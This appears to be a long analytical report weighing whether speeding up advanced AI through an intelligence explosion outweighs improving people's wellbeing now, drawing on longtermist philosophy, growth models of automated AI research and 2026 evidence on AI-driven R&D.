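# Does a coming intelligence explosion make present human wellbeing matter less than getting advanced AI sooner?

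## What the claim says and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than human researchers alone could raise them. Some people who expect one soon argue that almost everything of value lies after it, so bringing it forward does more good than improving people's lives in the meantime. On this view, money and talent that now go to clinics, clean water or cash for poor families would do more good if they went to building advanced AI. The claim combines a forecast about technology with several contested positions in moral philosophy, so a person can accept the forecast and still reject the conclusion.

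The strongest version of the claim starts from concern for people, including those alive now. It holds that few years remain before advanced AI, and that even a very successful aid programme improves those years only for some people and only in part. The years afterwards could be very many, and each could be far better than any so far, with cures for most diseases, material plenty and perhaps a much larger civilisation. If advanced AI arrives a month earlier, everybody alive gets an extra month of that better life, and some people live to see it who would otherwise have died just before it. Any larger civilisation also starts a month sooner.

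The claim would change where helping a sick child ranks among the things worth doing, but it doesn't imply that the child's pain counts for less than it did. The philosopher Nick Beckstead corrects himself on this point in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He first writes that he now considers reducing suffering on factory farms much less important than he used to, because it does little to shape the far future. He then amends this to less important in comparison with other things.

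In this report, acceleration means making advanced AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Near-term wellbeing means people's health, income, safety and quality of life in the years before advanced AI arrives.

### The ideas behind the claim

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

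Many people who quote Good stop there, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, does in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. But Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge includes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Leaving out the condition makes Good's sentence a plain reason to hurry, when it is a reason only if people can control the machine. Vinge thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

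Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His abstract opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Current writers put more weight on the effects on the rest of science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect large benefits, including longer healthy lives and material abundance. They also expect new weapons of mass destruction, a risk that whoever controls the AI seizes power, and decisions that come too fast for institutions to handle. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times the speed, with the Cuban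 Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours.

People on both sides weigh such uncertain prospects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for certain. Beckstead acknowledges that any single project will very probably do little for humanity's long-term prospects, so the case for trying depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous value. He also admits, without offering a solution, that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to a view he calls fanaticism, on which any non-zero chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any chance of a finitely good one.

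Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the main one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) splits the strong view into an axiological thesis, about which options are best, and a deontic thesis, about what people ought to do. Someone can accept the axiological thesis and reject the deontic one, for instance because they think the best option sometimes demands too much.

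Both theses need a reason to count distant benefits at full weight. Beckstead takes one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering the same injury. If harms lose 5% of their weight each year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, which Beckstead finds very implausible.

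Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves and Tarsney report in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the common definition of an existential catastrophe covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life as well as the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify, even if everyone survived.

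How bad extinction would be depends on who counts. On the impersonal view, possible future people count, so extinction would lose the value of every generation that would have followed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a person-affecting view for its calculations, in the sense that what matters is how things go for people who already exist. On that view, extinction would deprive those people of the rest of their lives, which is a terrible loss but a far smaller one. On intermediate views, creating a happy person is good, but less good than helping an existing person by the same amount. Beckstead thinks these views make little difference to his case, because the number of possible future people is so large that even a modest fraction of their value would be enormous.

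### Six premises

The claim needs all of the following.

1. An intelligence explosion is likely, and its results would be good.
2. The value that lies after it dwarfs the value of the years before it.
3. Extra money or effort can bring it forward.
4. Bringing it forward does not raise the risk of catastrophe enough to cancel the gain.
5. Helping people now really competes with bringing it forward.
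6. No moral rule forbids giving up present people's wellbeing for the sake of speed.

Public debate focuses on the first two premises and tends to leave the others, such as premise 3, unexamined. Beckstead says that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. Edison therefore contributed the value of having electric light sooner, not its whole value. The same applies to anyone who joins or funds an AI project. Even if advanced AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, an extra engineer contributes only the value of having it arrive sooner than it would have without them. In an industry that already employs many engineers, the difference might be minutes.

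Premise 5 is less obvious than it looks, because helping people can also speed up progress. A child who regains her sight may grow up to be more productive, and her parents have more time for other work. Beckstead calls these consequences ripple effects and thinks they can exceed the benefit to the child. If he is right, some health spending also contributes to progress, though it is probably a slow and indirect route to advanced AI.

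Beckstead sets premise 6 aside. He asks how good it would be to shape the far future, but leaves open how much the present generation must sacrifice for it. So a reader could accept his whole dissertation and still hold that nobody may let a child die of a curable disease to speed up research by a day.

An inequality shows how the other five fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an explosion comes and goes well. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year before it and *v*₁ the value of a year after a good one. Let *t* be the time by which some extra effort brings it forward, *r* the amount by which haste lowers the chance of a good outcome, *V* the value of the whole good future, and *B* the good that the same effort would have done for people now. Assume also that the good future ends on the same date however early it begins. Speed then does more good, roughly, only if

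*p* × *t* × (*v*₁ − *v*₀) > *r* × *V* + *B*.

Premise 1 is about *p*, premise 2 about the sizes of *v*₁ and *V*, premise 3 about the size of *t*, premise 4 about the size of *r*, and premise 5 about whether *B* belongs in the sum. Premise 6 is not in the calculation because no calculation of this kind can settle it.

Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all six are true at about 26%. Independence is a poor assumption here, because whatever makes an explosion more likely and faster may also make it more dangerous. Still, the calculation shows that the premises can be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely.

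### Three comparisons that people run together

The claim is about choices between getting advanced AI sooner and helping people now. For example, a software engineer might have to choose between a job at a company that trains ever more capable AI models and one at a charity that runs rural clinics.

Speed competes with safety when a company has finished training a model and can either release it on Monday or spend three more months testing it. Neither option directly helps or harms a clinic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, has favoured each side at different times. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page he wrote with Nate Soares, he recalls trying for several years to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match what people want, "didn't come free". In an earlier essay,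 *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes the belief behind that haste, which was that if humanity survived long enough, the great transition would happen and would be too smart to go wrong. That belief is premise 4, held on faith. His change of mind shows that a person can stop wanting to rush advanced AI without wanting its benefits any less, though it proves nothing about the size of the risk.

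Safety competes with present welfare when a donor must choose between AI safety research and malaria nets. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who posts under a pseudonym, describes a version of this choice in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* The biologist had pledged to give to charity but felt unable to do anything about AI safety. The biologist reasoned that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, there will be nobody left to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need help so badly, so either way the money should go to global health now. Believing in imminent superintelligence therefore led this donor to give to present welfare more urgently, although that belief is supposed to make present welfare matter less. The reasoning is sound about when to give, but it doesn't address whether a gift to safety research would have done more good.

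An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A person may decide that safety research matters more than malaria nets because the future is so large, and then mistakenly conclude that faster AI does too, for the same reason. The phrase "astronomical waste" makes this mistake easier because it is used in two senses. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, used it for the value lost through delay, before arguing that anyone who counts all future people should put safety first. Later writers typically use it for the value lost if that large future never arrives or turns out badly, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show whether a speaker wants to hurry or to be careful.

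### Why a vast future is not yet a reason for speed

Beckstead's dissertation separates these matters. He starts with the world's "development trajectory", a rough summary of how the future unfolds. One can picture it as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness or the state of science over time. On his account, an action can do good in three ways.

Proximate benefits are fairly short-run and predictable, such as restoring a blind child's sight or helping an old lady across the street. Speeding up development moves the world along the same course sooner, as when an invention arrives a few years early. Trajectory changes alter the course itself. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case. Writing the US Constitution is a milder one, since its framers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

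The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, considers both temporary and permanent increases in the speed of progress. A permanent increase would make all later progress faster. People who want to accelerate AI usually just want the same explosion to happen earlier.

Beckstead compares the three by size. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. That makes an expected future of at least 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Making the present century go twice as well would add the equivalent of one extra century, a hundredth as much. He estimates that speeding up technological and moral progress would gain some decades at best. Even though the far future is overwhelmingly important in this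 calculation, speeding up progress matters far less than reducing the risk of extinction.

His probabilities are guesses, and the ranking of risk reduction above speed depends on them. If the expected future is 10 million years instead of 10 billion, the same one-in-a-million cut in risk adds only 10 years, less than a speed-up of decades would. But a shorter expected future weakens the claim that nearly all value lies ahead, on which the case for speed also depends.

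The inequality leads to the same result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a good explosion is one half, that a year after it is worth ten years now, and that some effort brings it forward by a month. The expected gain is about four and a half months of the present world's wellbeing. If the good future would last 1,000 years and a catastrophe would leave nothing, an added catastrophe risk of about 1 in 27,000 cancels that gain. If it would last a million years, an added risk of about 1 in 27 million is enough. The gain from the month is the same in both cases, but a catastrophe destroys more when the future is longer, which strengthens the case for caution.

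A defender of speed can answer that haste might lower the risk, a possibility Beckstead takes seriously. In one rough calculation, he supposes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends in extinction. If humanity gets through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, and the chance of war falls by a hundredth, the effect on survival adds about 100 expected years of civilisation, a hundred times the year gained directly. Beckstead says he would be open to an equally rough calculation in which the speed-up loses 100 expected years, but he doubts that the effects cancel out. On his figures, the case for acceleration therefore depends mainly on whether faster development makes catastrophe more or less likely, which cannot be determined from the size of the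 future.

The next section covers how likely an explosion is and how soon it would help anyone (premise 1). The two after it estimate the value of an earlier arrival (premise 2), first if all future people count and then for people alive today. Later sections cover the effect of speed on risk (premise 4), what extra money buys in AI and in health (premises 3 and 5), and the moral objections (premise 6). The last two cover public arguments for speed or delay and the conclusions the evidence supports.

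## How likely an intelligence explosion is and how soon it would help people

In the inequality above, *p* is the chance that an explosion happens and turns out well. It depends first on how hard it is to find the next good idea. AI systems already help researchers build better AI systems, but that leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### The loop and its threshold

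An AI company can use its models to do AI research. The models write training code, run experiments and look for ways to get better performance from the same chips. When they succeed, the company has models that are smarter or cheaper to run, so it can do more research in the next round.

Feedback loops like this are common, and most don't lead to runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Growth usually doesn't run away because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has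 required more and more researchers.

A short model in the same paper gives the condition for the loop to win anyway. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, roughly how much useful work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let *E* be research effort. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ is how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, effort *E* grows in proportion to the software level *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* = λ/β is above 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

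Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. If λ is 1.32, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 20 months, and the tenth takes less than a month. If λ is 0.68, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last. The first five then take just over four years, and the tenth takes nearly four years. AI does all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

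Chan and colleagues take their empirical values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* equals the average of these estimates and the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. But the estimates are very uncertain, and two of the three ranges include values below 1.

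The estimates may also be too high. Software and computing power grew together in the years they cover, so some gains that look like the result of better ideas may have depended on having more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. At the extreme, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware can only run so fast.

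### Fast progress without a runaway loop

Technological progress could speed up a great deal even if *r* is below 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would accelerate itself, but their main argument relies on trends that don't require this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, as of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let AI companies run about 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the first growth rate at about 600 times the second, dividing 2,400% by 4%. The ratio is only about 80 if both rates are continuously compounded, so the 600 figure makes the argument look a little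 stronger.

Either way, AI would quickly go from doing a small share of the world's research to doing nearly all of it. If AI systems did 1% as much research as humans and their effort grew 25-fold a year, they would catch up in about 17 months. A year later they would be doing about 25 times as much as humans.

These trends may well slow, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative scenario. In it, AI research effort matches that of the world's human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Each year, algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient and the chips for running AI double. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

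They next ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate each other's work, they estimate an increase of about 600-fold. The conservative scenario would produce more than three hundred years' worth of progress. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the required increase to 10,000-fold, there would be a thousand times more effort than necessary.

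All of this is measured from the point when AI can do nearly all the thinking that research involves. Until then, 25 times as many AI assistants may only leave more work waiting for the few people who can do what AI can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades and possibly well within one. But they infer this from test scores and the length of tasks that models can complete, and they acknowledge that benchmarks differ from real-world work.

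### What could hold it back

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a stronger thesis, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the growth this requires is implausible because ideas get harder to find, any process is limited by its slowest part, and hardware eventually reaches physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do.

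Defenders can grant the first point, because the models above already include it. The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and Thorstad's general argument can't settle that for AI research. The case for a century of progress in a decade also doesn't need AI to become orders of magnitude smarter than people, since a vast number of AIs that are competent researchers would be enough. His point about slow parts is harder to answer. If half the work in a project takes as long as before, the project can go at most twice as fast, however much AI speeds up the other half.

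Computing power for experiments is one possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, which would reduce the need for large experiments, but nobody has shown how far this method can go. A large training run can also take three months or more. Extra researchers don't shorten it, though they can keep improving a model after its initial training.

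According to the same paper, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. The shortage would affect mathematics and programming less because a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can produce many maths problems, keep the ones that check out and learn from those. A computer can't check in the same way whether a drug prevents heart attacks. The data shortage may therefore delay medical research without holding up the work AI companies do on their own products.

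Running many copies of an AI may also lead to fewer discoveries than the ten-million-fold growth in research effort suggests. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems. The futurist Ramez Naam, however, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that in experiments so far, running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. He admits that the experimental data are thin.

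MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could do so much thinking that it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most informative physical experiments. They add that old data and good simulations could replace some new experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that total progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could produce a century's worth even if medicine did not advance at all.

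That last reply works for their thesis but not for the claim that speed matters more than present wellbeing. Hospital patients gain nothing from a century of progress in mathematics until it leads to a treatment. An explosion could meet every criterion for speed and still leave out, for some years, the fields where those patients most need progress.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index in September 2026 of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the figure was below 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic also warned that letting AI evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk, according to Business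 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking what Claude did.

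In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test whether the loop could already sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, and that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

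The actual gain per point is estimated from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since its coding tool came out in February 2025, so a fourfold increase in productivity works out at about 9% per point. At that level, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

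In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for an intelligence explosion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers who estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures instead of the fourfold gain, the formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also gives a loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much AI speeds up a researcher.

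Later evidence favours the higher estimates. METR staff examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, they found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and they ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cautions that METR's report relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data that outsiders cannot see.

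This is a sharp change from the spring, when Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research doubted both that estimate and the fourfold productivity figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough to double progress. If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's estimate was too cautious.

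An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a company can double its pace once with better tools without speeding up any further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, concludes from the doubling that Anthropic has largely met this definition. But METR found that AI mainly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

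AI capabilities can also improve faster for other reasons. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. Neither shows that AI was taking over research. Early signs of an intelligence explosion might look the same as rapid progress by human engineers, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

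Forecasts range widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In August 2025, experts in a METR pilot study gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute, a measure combining chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark put a 60% chance on an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. After METR's report, the AI commentator thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of superintelligence able to fully automate AI research in 2027 was below 50%, but "not so far under". He thought some people were overreacting to the report.

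An intelligence explosion within a few years is therefore a real possibility, but nobody can give it a firm probability. A high chance of much faster AI research is easier to defend than a high chance of a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in tasks such as software and mathematics, more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### From capability to longer lives

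The best-known forecast of the benefits comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would bring as much progress in biology in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He thought this could end most cancers and nearly all natural infectious disease. He reasoned that a few broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that more intelligence would produce more of them.

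Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so even this very optimistic forecast puts many of the cures years after that. Intelligence alone can't remove the delay, because cells and animals need time to grow and trials in people take time. Amodei was also less confident that the benefits would reach poor countries than that AI would invent the technologies.

Designing a new medicine can be a small part of the wait for it, as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a design within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. This was during an emergency, when governments paid for factories before anyone knew the vaccine worked, whereas an ordinary drug commonly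 spends most of a decade in trials.

AI could shorten drug development by finding better candidates, since most drugs that enter trials fail. Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and that fewer patients are needed to test a drug with a large effect. His argument is plausible for an infection that clears up in a week, but less so for a treatment against ageing, because doctors would have to follow patients for many years unless they could trust a blood test to predict the outcome.

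Someone then has to make the treatment and get it to people. Chan and colleagues observe that a vaccine, unlike a virus that copies and spreads itself, has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each recipient. Robots might eventually do much of this work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines with little human labour. They think it would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

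HIV treatment shows how long the last stage can take. In 1996 doctors reported that combinations of three drugs could hold the virus down, and the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half the following year. The drugs then cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, only about 400,000 of the roughly six million people who needed treatment in low- and middle-income countries were getting it, according to the World Health Organization. The remaining obstacles were price, patents, and a lack of money and clinics.

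AI shows a similar gap between ability and everyday effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Noahpinion thinks machines now beat people at almost every mental task, which is open to dispute, but its observation that the world nevertheless "remains much the same" is hard to deny.

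HIV was a hard case. A superintelligent AI might also help with logistics, prices and politics, but governments would still have to listen to it.

### What nearness and delay do to the case for speed

The sooner an intelligence explosion is due, the less time hurrying can save, although people who expect one soon often take its nearness as a reason to hurry. If advanced AI will arrive in two years anyway, nobody can bring it forward by more than two years, and most efforts would gain far less. A data centre that takes three years to build would be finished too late to help, and so would a doctorate that takes four. If the explosion is 20 years away, hurrying could save more time, but there are also 20 years of ordinary life to improve in the meantime, so the argument that few years remain no longer works.

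A fixed delay between advanced AI and its benefits to people does not by itself reduce the gain from getting AI sooner. If cures always came exactly ten years after advanced AI, bringing the AI forward by a month would bring the cures forward by a month too. The gain shrinks when some of the steps between the AI and the benefits would not also happen sooner. If doctors had found the HIV drug combinations a year earlier, American patients would probably have been treated about a year earlier. Patients in Malawi would have been treated a year earlier only if cheap generics and foreign aid had also come a year earlier, and those depended on manufacturers and governments as well as on the discovery.

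So *t* in the inequality should measure how much sooner people benefit, which may be less than how much sooner the AI arrives. In the earlier example, getting AI a month sooner had an expected gain of about four and a half months of the present world's wellbeing. If that month brings the benefits forward by only ten days on average, the gain falls to a month and a half. With a good future of 1,000 years, an added risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 80,000 would then cancel the gain, down from about 1 in 27,000.

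People can also shorten the delay directly. Trial networks, vaccine factories and rural clinics would bring the benefits of advanced AI to patients sooner without changing when it arrives, and they would help people in the meantime.

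## What earlier arrival is worth if all future people count

On the impersonal view, a happy person born a million years from now counts as much as a patient in a clinic today. No other common view gives the future so much weight, so the claim that almost everything of value lies ahead should be strongest on this one. The case for getting advanced AI sooner is not strongest on this view, although many people assume it is.

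### What a second of delay costs

The best-known calculation of how much is lost through delay is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". It starts with the roughly 10 trillion (10¹³) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom uses estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If a simulated brain has experiences like a real one's, each star could support 10²⁵ people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

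If each of these people lives for a century, every century that the supercluster goes unsettled means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. A second of delay then prevents more than ten trillion lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

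The loss in these calculations consists of people who never come to exist, not people who die. The figures also depend on humanity settling the stars and finding them uninhabited. Bostrom limits his estimate to one supercluster partly because a larger region is more likely to contain another civilisation by the time humans arrive.

Taken at face value, the figures support extreme haste, because bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom adds that non-utilitarians who value friendship, knowledge or beauty will reach the same conclusion, as long as they add up value across people and don't count it for less because it comes later.

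### Why Bostrom puts safety first

Bostrom then rejects the argument for haste because it leaves out the chance that humanity never settles the stars. He says lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

To derive the figure, suppose that a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, with each year as good as any other. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point adds 1% of a billion years in expectation, which is 10 million years. A delay of 10 million years takes the same amount away. The true figure is higher because galaxies last for several billion years, and because a delay takes nothing away in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival is one half, the break-even delay for a billion-year future is nearly 20 million years.

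By the same calculation, a project that brings the good future forward by a year does harm overall if it raises the risk of catastrophe by more than about one in a billion, because a year is a billionth of a billion years. Nobody can estimate a new data centre's effect on human survival nearly that precisely.

The size of the future doesn't change this. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* includes Newberry's estimates of the number of lives in several possible futures, including some with digital minds (conscious AIs). We can use these estimates to work out how much a single year is worth.

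| Possible future | How long it lasts | Lives per year | One year as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, no digital minds | 1 million years | 10⁸ | 1 in a million |
| Solar System, no digital minds | 10 billion years | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Milky Way, no digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10²³ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³² | 1 in 10 trillion |

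The extra risk worth taking to avoid a year's delay depends on how large a share of the whole future that year is. Delay can sound so terrible because the number of lives in a year rises enormously down the table, but a year is a smaller share of the longer futures, so less extra risk is worth taking to save it.

The argument that present welfare matters little because the future is so large also applies to getting advanced AI five years early. Like a malaria programme, those five years affect only a tiny part of all the life there might ever be. A defender of speed can reply that a billionth of something enormous is still far more than the malaria programme achieves. On these assumptions that is correct, provided that speed has no effect at all on risk.

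### Leaving out the next hundred years

In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill write that people evaluating actions can often, to begin with, "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years". On their view, short-run effects do little more than break ties.

In the more careful 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their benchmark for what money can do in the near term is malaria bednets, which save a life for around $4,000. They deny that such benefits are small in any absolute sense. They also allow that bednets might turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

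The claim depends on giving distant welfare its full weight. Greaves and MacAskill point out that with a discount of 1% a year, even an infinite future after the first century would be worth less than that century. They put it at about a third as much, though the correct figure is closer to three fifths. At that rate, avoiding one percentage point of risk would also be worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. This would rescue the case for speed, but only by dropping its original premise that the vast future counts in full.

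Ignoring the first hundred years excludes the benefits of bednets, but it also excludes nearly all the extra months of health and plenty that an earlier intelligence explosion would give to people now alive. Advocates of speed rarely mention this. For example, the rule ignores the benefit to a cancer patient whom advanced AI cures in 2034 instead of 2035. The only remaining question is whether people living after about 2126 will be better off because AI came sooner.

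### Faster growth in a world with limits

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks general progress does very little for people that far in the future. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), he accepts that progress has made life much better and that more of it would help people for at least the next century, but his argument is about what happens after that.

Growth has to level off long before humanity runs out of time. Christiano uses the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if the economy grew at just 1% of its present rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Progress will therefore have more or less finished by the time our distant descendants are alive, whether or not earlier generations sped it up.

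He imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, and then all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

General progress doesn't obviously make humanity safer either. Christiano thinks people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently alter the future. Faster technology brings both these problems and the means of dealing with them sooner. He therefore considers it about ten times more important to get some kinds of progress ahead of others than to speed everything up. He writes that faster AI would greatly benefit the present generation, but he thinks understanding where AI is going probably matters more.

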